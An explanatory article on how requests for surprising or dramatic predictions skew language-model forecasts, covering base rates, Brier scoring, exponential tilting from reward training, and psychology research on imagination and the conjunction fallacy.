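# How asking for surprising predictions distorts the forecasts of language models

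## What do forecast, base rate and framing mean here?

Language models are the programs behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT, and people often ask them about the future. Many users ask for a bold or surprising prediction, then read the answer as a statement of what will happen. Asking this way changes what the assistant writes. Some of the change is legitimate, since a user who asks for an unusual outcome should get one. But the request can also distort the forecast by making an outcome look more likely than the evidence warrants.

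Take one government and three requests about it. A user could ask what will most likely happen to it next year. The same user could ask what surprising thing could happen to it, or could ask for a gripping account of its year. Suppose that a careful forecaster, knowing everything public about this imaginary country, would put the chances as follows:

| What happens within the year | Probability |
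|---|---|
| The government continues unchanged | 80% |
| It reshuffles, moving ministers between posts | 15% |
| It calls an early election | 4% |
| It collapses, losing power without an election | 1% |

If more than one of these happens in a year, only the one lowest in the table counts, so the outcomes never overlap and their probabilities add up to 100%.

The right answer to the plain question is that the government will probably continue unchanged. If the user asks for a surprise, the right answer is an early election or a collapse, even though neither would happen in 19 out of 20 such years. Replying "nothing much will change" to that request would be useless, while predicting a collapse in answer to the plain question would be misleading. The gripping account needs no probability, and it succeeds if the story is coherent and keeps the reader interested. For example, the junior coalition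 partner might walk out over the budget in March and the prime minister resign in June.

### Forecasts, scenarios and request framing

A forecast is a claim about a future event that carries a probability and that someone can score once the outcome is known. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a pundit who says that a politician "could get elected", and who can claim to have been right whether the politician wins or loses. The paper tests a model on events from a prediction market inside Google, where employees trade a play currency on what will happen. Each event had a condition and an expiry date. "Company X has a successful first quarter" is too vague for such a market, but "Company X makes a net profit in the first quarter" is specific enough. Without a date, a prediction that something will happen can never be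 proved wrong, because the event could still happen later. "The government is in trouble" becomes a forecast only when it is replaced by a claim such as "there is a 4% chance that the government calls an early election by 31 December".

A scenario is a story of how events might unfold, written to explore a possibility rather than estimate its likelihood. Climate researchers rely heavily on scenarios. The preface to *Workshop on the Use of Scenarios in the Sixth Assessment Report* (2023), from the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, describes them as "neither predictions nor forecasts". Scenario writers start from a consistent set of assumptions, for instance about prices or the pace of technological change, and work out what would follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses separate names for its forecasts of AI capabilities, which its writers developed with the Forecasting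 Research Institute, and its four scenarios from the OECD, which range from stagnation to acceleration. A scenario about a government collapsing can be excellent even if the collapse has a probability of 1%, because its purpose is to show what a collapse would involve.

Request framing is the part of a request where the user specifies what kind of answer they want (likely, surprising, dramatic) without adding evidence about the event. If the user adds "The finance minister resigned this morning" to the plain question, that is evidence, and a good forecaster should revise the 80%. Adding "Give me something surprising" changes only the framing, so the forecast should stay at 80%, whichever outcome the answer names.

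Small differences in framing can matter even when neither question asks for a surprising answer. *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments* compares asking people who will win a contest with asking them how likely each result is. In both cases, people leaned toward the contestant they wanted to win, but they did so more strongly when predicting the winner. The gap persisted when both questions allowed only two answers, so the finer scale of a likelihood question doesn't explain it.

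### Base rates and reference classes

A forecast like 4% usually starts from a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases. If 8 out of 200 comparable years brought an early election, the base rate is 4%. Those 200 years are the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate the base rate. The forecaster has to choose this class, and no formula determines which one is right for this government. All democracies since 1945 would give one base rate, coalition governments another, and coalitions in the last year of their term probably a much higher one.

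People easily ignore base rates once they have a description. In the best-known demonstration, from *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told one group that the people in a set of personality sketches were drawn from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group that they were drawn from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. One sketch described Dick, who is 30, married, able, motivated and well liked by his colleagues. Kahneman and Tversky wrote this sketch to give no hint of his profession. Both groups gave a median estimate of 50% for the chance that Dick was an engineer. When later asked about a man they knew nothing about, the groups correctly answered 30% and 70%.

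Those were the correct answers for Dick too. People had set aside good information in favor of worthless information, apparently because the worthless information was about Dick in particular. A gripping account of a government's year contains many details that are specific and worthless in the same way, although Kahneman and Tversky tested people with personality sketches, not political stories.

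### Scoring a forecast

What happens to one government in one year can't show whether 80% was a good forecast. If the government collapses, the forecaster may have been careless or unlucky. Checking takes many forecasts, and the first thing to check is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of 50 events a 20% chance, about 10 should happen. If 20 happen, the actual rate is 40%, and the forecaster's probabilities in that range are too low.

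The meteorologist Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, made this kind of comparison for 85 rain forecasts. It rained more often when the forecaster gave higher probabilities, but only about half the time when the forecaster gave 80% or more.

Well-calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. Someone who gives every government the base rate of 4% every year may be perfectly calibrated without ever identifying which government is about to face an election. These forecasts lack what Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call sharpness, which is how far forecasts concentrate on particular outcomes. They say the aim is as much sharpness as calibration allows.

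The Brier score rewards both qualities. For yes-or-no events, it is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) illustrates it with rain. A forecaster who says 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it rains and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it stays dry. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whether or not it rains.

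(Brier's original version adds up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it runs from 0 to 2 and comes out at twice the modern figure. Converted to the modern scale, ten actual forecasts in the 1950 paper scored 0.095. Saying 30% every day, the share of days on which it did rain, would have scored 0.21.)

The property that matters most here is that exaggeration doesn't pay. Let *p* be what the forecaster believes and *q* the number the forecaster gives. The event happens with probability *p* and costs (1 − *q*)²; it fails to happen with probability 1 − *p* and costs *q*². The expected score is therefore

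*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The term *p*(1 − *p*) reflects how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster can't change it. The other term is a penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *q* = *p*. For the early election, a forecaster who believes 4% and says 4% expects a score of 0.0384. Saying 30% to sound bold worsens the expected score to 0.106, and saying 0% to sound certain worsens it slightly, to 0.04. Gneiting and Raftery call a scoring rule strictly proper when only the honest report has the best expected score. Brier had made the same point less formally, writing that a forecaster who puts down nothing but zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

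Asking for a surprising prediction therefore need not reduce accuracy. An answer that names the early election and gives it a 4% probability has the same expected score as a dull answer that gives it the same probability.

### How a language model produces an answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous quantity of text and learns to predict how text continues. The result is a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on chosen examples and rewarding it for outputs that people prefer or that pass a check for correctness. When a user types a request, the model calculates a probability for every fragment of text that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. These probabilities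 depend on the preceding text, including the request, so the word "surprising" can shift the probabilities of everything that comes after it.

These are probabilities of words, which are easy to confuse with probabilities of events. Because the model picks its words partly at random, the same request can produce different answers, and a researcher can count them. The sample frequency of an outcome is the share of a model's repeated answers to one request in which that outcome appears. This can differ greatly from the probability of the event. In *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat were given five tries at each version of a request to flip a coin or roll a die, and they answered heads every time and 4 every time. The sample frequency of a 4 was 100%, while its probability on a fair die is about 17%. Similarly, if a model named an early election in seven out of ten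 answers to the request for a surprise, that would show which surprise it tends to pick, not how likely the election is.

A stated probability is the number a person or model gives when asked how likely an event is, and it is usually the better thing to read. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports a comparison on nine tasks in which models had to reproduce the spread of answers that people give. Most general-purpose models came closer when they wrote out the whole distribution than when the researchers built one from repeated single answers. (Repetition has another use. Lu put each question to each model five times and averaged the stated numbers, which smooths out noise and still yields a stated probability.)

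The frequency of an answer across samples sometimes indicates how likely it is to be right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each of a large set of quiz and mathematics questions. In base models that replied directly, the share of samples giving the most common answer matched that answer's accuracy well. When about 70% of the samples agreed, the answer was right about 70% of the time. Post-training with reinforcement learning, the stage that uses rewards, broke this match.

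Other measurements of post-training are less uniform. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that tuning a model to follow instructions raised its accuracy by 3.7% and its calibration error by 13.1%, on average across six models. But in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), where models sorted users' messages by purpose, calibration got worse in five of eight pairs of models and better in the other three. All of this work concerns questions that already have an answer. It gives a reason to test an assistant's numbers for future events before trusting them, but it doesn't establish how much to correct them.

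### Reader error and model error

An implied probability is the likelihood a reader would infer from an answer that states none. For example, if the assistant responds to a request for a surprising prediction with only "the government could call an early election", the reader will still form an estimate of how likely that is. Experiments suggest that the implied probability can be far too high.

*People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) describes an earlier study in which participants saw how often different amounts of sea-level rise occurred. They picked 45 cm, which had a frequency of 10%, as a "possible" rise, but later put its chance at 50%. The word "can" has a similar effect. In *Can > Will* (Teigen and Filkuková, 2013), people were given figures for laptop batteries that lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. Speakers tended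 to say that a battery *can* last 3.5 hours, the rare maximum, but people took statements with "can" to describe probable outcomes.

Reader error is the understandable mistake of taking a selected outcome for a likely one. When Juanchich and colleagues let people word their own predictions, only 15% of the predictions concerned extreme outcomes. Most people chose the middle of the range, where the most common outcome lay. A reader who expects predictions to work this way will misjudge one chosen for its interest. Such a prediction tends toward the extremes, since participants in the same series of experiments rated extreme predictions as more interesting and the most common outcomes as more useful.

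Model error is a different failure, in which the model's own stated probability changes. Suppose the user asks for a surprising outcome and its probability, and the model names the early election and gives it 15%. Asked a plain question with the same evidence, the model gives it 4%. Stated probabilities can shift with the form of a request. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models identical evidence and asked for either a single estimate or five weighted estimates. Asking for five made answers at the extreme ends of the scale less common in all 15 model set-ups, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. Jhang varied the answer format and never asked for a surprise, so the result doesn't show whether asking for one shifts the probabilities.

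To test for model error, a researcher asks for the probability of one precisely defined event under a plain framing and a surprising one, in separate conversations with the same evidence, and compares the two answers. To test for reader error, the researcher shows people the answer with its number removed, asks how likely they think the event is, and compares their estimates with the model's number. Judging whether 4% was a good forecast requires comparing forecasts with outcomes, which neither test does.

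The errors can also compound. A model can give a 15% probability to an event that has a 4% chance of happening, and the reader can then take the chance to be 50%. Printing the probability beside the outcome is the obvious remedy for the reader's error. It doesn't correct the model's error, and could make it more harmful, because "15%" looks more like the result of a calculation than "could" does.

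## Why does asking for a surprising outcome change the answer when no belief has changed?

Even if the four probabilities for the government stay fixed at 80%, 15%, 4% and 1%, the answer has to change when a user asks for a surprising outcome, because that request rules out the most likely one.

### Conditioning on a notable year

The simplest reading of the request is: set aside the years in which nothing notable happens, and say what happens in the others. If only an early election or a collapse counts as notable, those other years make up 5% of the total, and

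P(early election | notable) = 4% / 5% = 80%,

where the bar means "given". A collapse takes the remaining 20%. If a reshuffle counts too, the shares become 75% for a reshuffle, 20% for an election and 5% for a collapse. The right answer therefore depends on where the user draws the line, which the request rarely specifies. Wherever the line falls, the outcomes that qualify keep their proportions, so an election stays four times as likely as a collapse.

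A developer could produce such answers with a filter. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes one for a chatbot that must never curse. Whenever the model generates a text containing a curse, the program discards the text and draws another. Clean texts keep their original probabilities relative to each other. If the program discarded forecasts of dull years instead, it would return surprises in exactly the proportions above. This procedure adds no evidence about the country and does not alter the model.

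### Tilting toward interest

A yes-or-no test is crude, since most people would find a collapse more interesting than an election. Tilting replaces the test with a sliding scale. It reweights each outcome by how interesting it is:

*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) · exp(*k* · *s*(*x*)) / *Z*.

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of outcome *x*, *s*(*x*) is its interest score, and *k* is how strongly the user wants interest. *Z* is whatever number makes the shares add up to 100%. Each extra point of interest multiplies an outcome's weight by the same factor, about 2.7 when *k* is 1 and 7.4 when *k* is 2. (Tilting is also a looser kind of conditioning. If the chance that a user would call an outcome notable is proportional to exp(*k* · *s*), Bayes' rule gives the same *q*.)

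With made-up interest scores of 0 to 3, the government's year looks like this:

| Outcome | Interest | *k* = 0 (plain question) | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues unchanged | 0 | 80% | 47% | 10% |
| Reshuffle | 1 | 15% | 24% | 14% |
| Early election | 2 | 4% | 17% | 27% |
| Collapse | 3 | 1% | 12% | 50% |

(The last column adds up to 101% because of rounding.) At *k* = 2, the most common answer is collapse, which happens in one year out of a hundred. The change is more abrupt than the columns show. "Continues unchanged" is the most common answer until *k* reaches about 1.46, when collapse overtakes it. The reshuffle and the election are never the most common answer. Around that point, all four shares are between 21% and 27%, so a slightly stronger request can change the most common answer from the most likely outcome to the least likely one.

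That result depends on the two answers having different scores. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that in a formula like this, two answers with equal scores keep their original ratio however strong the tilt. If the user found an election and a collapse equally interesting, the election would stay four times as common at any value of *k*. A collapse becomes the more common answer only because it scores one point higher, and the exponential turns that added point into a multiplication of its probability relative to the election's.

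Picking the best of several drafts has a similar effect. If a program draws 20 outcomes at random from the original probabilities and shows the user only the most interesting, the user sees a collapse 18% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18), an election 46%, a reshuffle 35%, and "continues unchanged" only 1%. With 69 draws, the user sees a collapse half the time, even though each draw still has only a 1% chance of producing one.

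### Mistaking the share for a probability

Imagine a researcher who sends the surprise request a thousand times to a model that tilts with *k* = 2. About 500 answers name a collapse. If the researcher reports that sample frequency as the chance of a collapse, the formula for the expected Brier score gives

0.01 × 0.99 + (0.496 − 0.01)² ≈ 0.246.

An honest forecast of 1% has an expected score of 0.0099. The misreported share scores about 25 times worse, nearly as bad as the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question.

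Conditioning can cause larger errors, even though it is the more conservative operation. The 80% is a sound estimate of the chance that a notable event, if one happens, will be an early election. But the unconditional chance of an early election is 4%, so someone who takes the 80% as a plain forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.616, compared with 0.0384 for a forecast of 4% (lower is better).

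Anyone who knows how the selection worked can reverse it. Multiplying the 80% by the 5% chance of a notable year recovers the 4%. For tilted shares, the reader divides each share by exp(*k* · *s*) and rescales the results to add up to 100%. This requires knowing *k* and every interest score, but in a real conversation the user has only the word "surprising" and one answer. It is safer to use the surprise request only to choose an outcome, and then get its probability from a plain question.

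### Rewarding interest in training

The tilt doesn't have to come from the user's request. Developers could build one into the model, because a common recipe for post-training has the same mathematics. In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and the training then aims to maximize

average reward − *β* · drift,

where *β* sets how much drift costs. Drift here means the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the logarithm of an answer's new probability divided by its old one, averaged over the answers the new model gives. It is zero if nothing changes and grows as the model favors answers it used to give rarely.

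At the best trade-off, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. For that to hold, the quantity *r*(*x*) − *β* · log(*π*(*x*) / *π*₀(*x*)) has to be the same for every answer, where *r* is the reward, *π*₀ the original model and *π* the trained one. Solving for *π* gives

*π*(*x*) = *π*₀(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*) / *β*) / *Z*.

Korbak and colleagues derive this formula and interpret it as a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gets the same result and describes it as "exponentially tilting" the base model by the reward. If the reward is interest, *k* is 1/*β*.

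We can check this with the running example. Suppose the original model names each outcome as often as it really happens, and let *β* be one half. Left unchanged, the model scores an average of 0.26 for interest, with no drift penalty. Training it to predict a collapse every time raises the interest score to 3 but adds a drift penalty of 2.30, for a total of 0.70. The mix in the *k* = 2 column scores 2.16 for interest, with a penalty of 1.12. Its total of about 1.05 is the highest any mix can reach.

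Korbak and colleagues show that without the penalty, maximizing reward puts all the probability on the top-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. In the example, the model would predict a collapse every time. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists four recent works that improved performance without the penalty (*β* = 0), though none used interest as the reward.

This derivation shows where an idealized training run would end up if it rewarded interesting forecasts, but real training can stop well short of that. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that it often makes little difference whether training uses an explicit penalty or stops early, once the model has drifted a set distance. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account leaves some regularities of real training unexplained. Researchers can, however, compute what the formula describes. *Revisiting scaling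 laws for reward optimization* (2026) applied the exponential weights directly to 8,192 sampled responses to each prompt, and reward grew with the amount of comparison data in the same way as when the researchers picked the best draft. None of these works shows that any company has rewarded an assistant for interesting forecasts.

Researchers have trained models to be surprising in other kinds of writing. In *Creative Preference Optimization*, Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025) used pairs of human answers to creativity tests, with one answer in each pair rated higher than the other. They gave a pair more weight in training if the better answer was diverse, novel, surprising or of high quality, and they could adjust how much each of these counted. They measured surprise by how improbable the text was according to a separate language model. The trained models wrote more surprising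 answers than the same models trained without these weights, and the quality stayed high. The tests included poems, metaphors and unusual uses for objects.

Forecasts weren't among them, and unlike a forecast, a surprising metaphor has no true frequency to get wrong. If a developer applied the same idea to events and scored each outcome by its improbability, −log *p*(*x*), the tilted probabilities would be proportional to *p*(*x*) raised to the power 1 − *k*. At *k* = 1, all four outcomes for the government would get 25%, whatever the model believed. At *k* = 2, the order would reverse, with a collapse at 75% and "continues unchanged" at about 1%.

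Answers that include numbers carry a further risk, because rewards apply to the whole answer and raters may well find "a 15% chance of collapse" more gripping than "a 1% chance of collapse". If they do, the inflated number becomes more likely under the same formula. Selection would then have produced model error, and asking the model for a probability would no longer protect the user. Only experiments can show whether this happens in practice.

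### Some surprise or this one

Surprising things happen every year, but any particular surprising event is still unlikely. If 20 independent events each have a 3% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 45.6%, but each event still has only a 3% chance. Even someone who learns that at least one of the 20 happened should give any particular one a probability of only about 6.6%, which is 3% divided by 45.6%.

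The 46% figure assumes that the 20 events are independent, but surprises often share a cause. A financial crisis, for example, can bring down a government, a bank and a currency in the same month. Suppose a crisis comes in one year out of ten and raises each event's chance to 21%, while in other years each has a 1% chance. Every event still has a 3% chance overall, but the chance of at least one falls from 46% to about 26%, because the surprises cluster, with about four in a typical crisis year and usually none in a calm one. The chance of at least one would be just 3% if all 20 events always happened together, and 60% if no two could happen in the same year. The average number of surprises per year is 0.6 in all of these cases, so that average alone doesn't determine how likely a year is to have at least one.

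The Danish bank Saxo publishes a real list of this kind every year, called "Outrageous Predictions". Saxo's *Executive Summary* of the 2026 list calls the predictions low-probability thought experiments, "not a house view or a forecast". Simonsen, in *When truth is stranger than fiction*, an article on the bank's site, searched the archive for the predictions that came closest to the truth and picked eight from the lists for 2013 to 2025. If each of those lists had eight predictions, as the 2026 summary does, together they would hold about a hundred.

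Some of the eight predictions were good. Gold did fall below $1,200 in 2013, and Bitcoin rose from about $800 to almost $20,000 in 2017, though not mainly for the reason the bank had given. Others were successes only by a generous standard. Gold was predicted to reach $3,000 in 2023 but didn't until March 2025. Nvidia was predicted to reach twice Apple's value in 2025, but peaked at almost 50% more than Apple. Simonsen was looking for successes and didn't count the misses, so the article gives no hit rate. It does show that a long list of predictions can easily include some that look successful afterwards, especially if a prediction can come true two years late and still count.

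### The cost of a detailed story

A user who asks for a surprise usually wants to hear how it would come about. Every step added to the story makes it less likely to happen exactly as told. If a story has five steps and each has a 70% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a chance of

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 17%.

A story with several steps can be unlikely even when each step is more likely than not. If each of ten steps has a 70% chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole story has about a 3% chance. People often judge a more detailed version of a story to be more likely than a simpler one, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy.

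Each 70% figure has to be the chance of a step given that the earlier ones have happened. A coalition partner's walkout may be unlikely in general but quite likely after a bitter fight over the budget, and the second probability is the one to multiply. If the 70% figures ignored the earlier steps, multiplying them would be wrong unless the steps were independent. The chance of five such events all happening in the same year could be anywhere from 0% to 70%, with 70% being the case where they always occurred together.

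The 17% is also the chance of the whole story, not the chance of its ending. A government can collapse over a budget, a scandal or a war, and the chance of a collapse is the sum over all the separate routes. The user can check a story against that total. In the running example, all the routes to a collapse add up to 1%, so a five-step story that ends in a collapse can't have more than a 1% chance, and its steps can't all have a 70% chance. Even if it were the only route, the steps would have to average about 40%, since 0.4⁵ is roughly 1%. If a model makes every step of such a story sound probable, at least one step is much less likely than it sounds, or the 1% is wrong.

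### Is a tilted answer correct because the user asked for it?

A defender of the tilted answer can say that it needs no excuse. The user wanted a surprise and got one. There is philosophical support for part of this. Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, argue that a good answer to a question needn't be the most probable one. Their example is Latif, who has to choose between four law schools. Past applicants with the same choice went to Yale 38% of the time, Harvard 30%, Stanford 20% and NYU 12%. "Yale" is a reasonable guess, although it is probably wrong. "Somewhere" is certain to be right and useless. They propose that people choose the guess with the highest value of

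P(guess) · *J*^*Q*,

where *Q* is the share of the possible answers that the guess rules out and *J* is how much the guesser values being informative. Since *J*^*Q* equals exp(*Q* · log *J*), this is a tilt toward informativeness. Above a *J* of 10.25, the best guess is "Yale". Between 2.80 and 10.25, it is "Yale or Harvard".

But "NYU" is not the best guess at any value of *J*, because it rules out exactly as many schools as "Yale" and is less likely to be true. Dorst and Mandelkern's general rule, Filtering, is that a guess shouldn't include one possible answer while leaving out a more probable one. Favoring interesting answers breaks this rule, since "collapse" leaves out three more probable outcomes. If ordinary guesses follow Filtering, a reader who mistakes a surprising prediction for an ordinary guess will wrongly conclude that it left out nothing more probable.

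Anyone who defends the answer as correct also has to specify which request it is correct for. Dorst and Mandelkern point out that a good guess depends on the question. "Yale" is a good answer to "Where will Latif go?", but the good answer to "Will he go to Yale?" is no. Similarly, "an early election" is the right answer to "Which notable thing is most likely?" but a bad answer to "What will happen next year?" A collapse, the favorite at *k* = 2, is wrong for both questions. It suits a user who would accept a much less likely prediction for a better story, and most users haven't told the model whether they would.

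A "surprising" prediction can even be one that the forecaster considers likely. For decades the investment strategist Byron Wien published an annual list of ten surprises. According to Blackstone's *Byron Wien and Joe Zidle Announce the Ten Surprises of 2022* (2022), Wien defined a surprise as an event that the average investor would give a one-in-three chance but that Wien believed had a better than 50% chance. Such a list consists of forecasts that someone can score. If everyone around the user expected the government to fall, the surprise in Wien's sense would be that it continues unchanged. A model that responds to "surprising" with a 1% outcome has chosen one meaning of the word, and the user may have intended the other.

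The tilted share would be the right number to report under an unusual method of scoring, which Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) consider in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. A judge takes a proper scoring rule and multiplies each score by a weight that depends on the outcome. The forecaster's best report is then the true probability times the weight, rescaled, which is a tilt. The best report is 80% for an early election if the judge counts only notable years, and 50% for a collapse if the judge weights outcomes by exp(2*s*). Lerch and colleagues present this as a defect of such scoring, because it encourages forecasters to misstate what they believe.

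They also simulated how misleading it can be. One imaginary forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to each of that forecaster's predictions. Over all cases, the extremist's average error was 2.51, against 0.64 for the good forecaster. But among the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's average error was lower, at 1.16 against 1.35, so an audience that remembered only those outcomes would have picked the worse forecaster.

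The defense works for the choice of outcome and for a probability stated with its condition, such as "if anything notable happens, there's an 80% chance it's an early election". It fails when someone applies that probability, or the confidence the answer conveys, to all years, including the uneventful ones that the request excluded. It also fails if the request has changed the stated probability of the event itself, because that change is a model error.

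People who didn't make the request can easily miss the condition attached to the answer. Saxo published its list for 2027 on 1 December 2026. *Project SunShade and Saxo's 2027 Outrageous Predictions* (Hannum, 2026) presented the list as scenarios and thought experiments. Charter'97's *Denmark's Saxo Bank Has Released "shocking Forecasts" For 2027* (2026) mentioned under the headline that the bank deals in unlikely events, but then reported that "according to the forecast" Nvidia's share price will fall by 65%, and that the bank "believes" President Trump will resign.

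## What does imagining an outcome in detail do to a person's estimate of its probability?

The story of a coalition partner walking out over the budget adds no evidence about the imaginary country, so the chance that its government collapses should stay at 1%. But psychologists have found since the 1970s that people who imagine or explain an outcome tend to think it more likely afterwards. Their experiments did not involve AI assistants, and in many of them people imagined the outcome themselves instead of reading a finished story.

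### Imagining a winner

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) had 97 undergraduates imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning gave him a better chance than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but their predictions of the team's record showed no such effect. In both experiments, some students also explained the event they had imagined, which made no further difference.

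Explaining an event can make it seem more likely, even to people who know it was made up. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes an experiment that Ross and colleagues published in 1977. Participants read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained in writing why the patient might later have, for instance, committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. Although they knew the later event was hypothetical, they thought the patient more likely to do whatever they had explained.

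Imagining an outcome can also make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues reported in 1985 that people who imagined a disease came to think they were more likely to catch it if they could picture it easily, but less likely if they struggled to. A surprising outcome is often hard to picture unaided, so asking readers to imagine it for themselves could lower their estimates. A fluent story probably prevents this, because the writer has already done the difficult part of the imagining.

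In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) tested whether imagining an event repeatedly changes how plausible it seems. Thirty Boston University students listed people, places and objects they knew, and the researchers combined these at random into prompts. For each prompt, a student had 12.5 seconds to imagine an encounter in the next five years that would feel positive, negative or neutral. Later the students imagined half of these events four times in one day and the other half once, then rated each event's plausibility from 1 to 5.

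Plausibility ratings for negative events averaged 2.27 after one round and 2.77 after four. Ratings for positive events averaged 2.47 and 2.81. Those for neutral events averaged 2.66 and 2.79, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. After four rounds, the students found all three kinds of event about equally plausible. Yet when 15 of them made estimates about their daily experiences over the next five years, they expected only 18% to be negative.

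Szpunar and Schacter had people rate plausibility rather than probability because probability ratings for such specific events might have been too low to show a difference. The result suggests that repetition makes dramatic outcomes seem more plausible to a greater extent than it does dull ones, but it would take another experiment to show the same effect on numerical forecasts of public events.

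### Ease of recall or a temporary assumption

Carroll explained the election result with the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. On this view, a person who has just imagined a collapse can easily think of reasons for one, and mistakes that ease for evidence that a collapse is likely.

Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed such experiments and gave a different account. To explain or imagine an outcome, people temporarily assume that it is true and check how well it fits what they know. The assumption affects how they see the problem, what information they look for and how they weigh it. Someone explaining the collapse might treat the government's thin majority as its fatal weakness, while someone explaining its survival might point out that the same majority has already lasted three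 years. Koehler argued that any task in which people treat a hypothesis as true raises their confidence in it and lowers their confidence in the alternatives.

An experiment by Hirt and Markman helps to separate these accounts. They gave students a page of facts about two fictional school football teams about to play each other. Students who explained a hypothetical convincing win by one team remembered more of the facts that favored it and rated it more likely to win. Either account could explain these first results.

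Other students explained two wins by the same team, one narrow and one convincing. They still recalled mostly facts that favored that team, but their predictions did not differ from those of students who had explained nothing. The average correlation between memory and prediction in these groups was −0.11, compared with 0.36 among students who had explained a single result, so biased recall can't be the whole explanation. Hirt and Markman concluded that considering a second version of the game had stopped the first from influencing the students' predictions, which fits Koehler's account better.

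The disease experiment is harder to reconcile with Koehler's explanation. If assuming that something is true were always enough to raise confidence, imagining a disease that is hard to picture should have made it seem more likely too. Koehler could reply that people noticed how badly the assumption fitted, but the result follows directly if people judge probability by how easily they can imagine an outcome. In Szpunar and Schacter's data, the students whose plausibility ratings rose most also tended to report larger increases in ease, detail and emotional arousal, which suggests that several factors contribute. Arousal had the strongest correlation (0.59). With 30 students and no separate manipulation of each factor, these correlations can't show which of them caused the rise.

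Naming an outcome may be enough to inflate its estimated probability. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006), in *Inflation of Conditional Predictions*, used word association, where the true frequencies are known. They showed 30 students pairs of Hebrew words and asked what percentage of people would answer the first word with the second. The students predicted 49.6% on average, but the actual figure was 9.4%. For weakly linked pairs, where about 4% of people gave the second word, they predicted 62%. The researchers argue that seeing the answer draws attention to whatever connects it with the first word, so the link looks more obvious than it would to someone who saw only the first word. A reader who sees "budget dispute" next to "government collapse" may make a similar mistake, although predicting word associations is very different from forecasting politics.

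People can easily make this kind of error about unlikely events. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes two experiments in which mock jurors considered a defendant's claim that a DNA match was a coincidence. The abstract reports that jurors gave the claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match. Some of the changes in wording that influenced the jurors did not change the strength of the evidence.

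### The conjunction fallacy

Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that people readily commit the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a detailed story more probable than a simpler version of it.

Tversky and Kahneman's most famous example is Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second option, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this error to representativeness, which means judging probability by how well a description matches a mental picture. Linda's description matches the picture of a feminist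 bank teller better than that of a bank teller.

Adding a detail that helps to explain an outcome can make the outcome seem more probable, just as resemblance can. Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% said it was more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. Only 29% made the same error when the age described a second, unrelated man and the heart attack still described the first.

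The test closest to a surprising prediction took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Tversky and Kahneman recruited 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations. The geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very high answers, was 0.14% for the suspension and more than three times as high, 0.47%, for the prediction that required both events.

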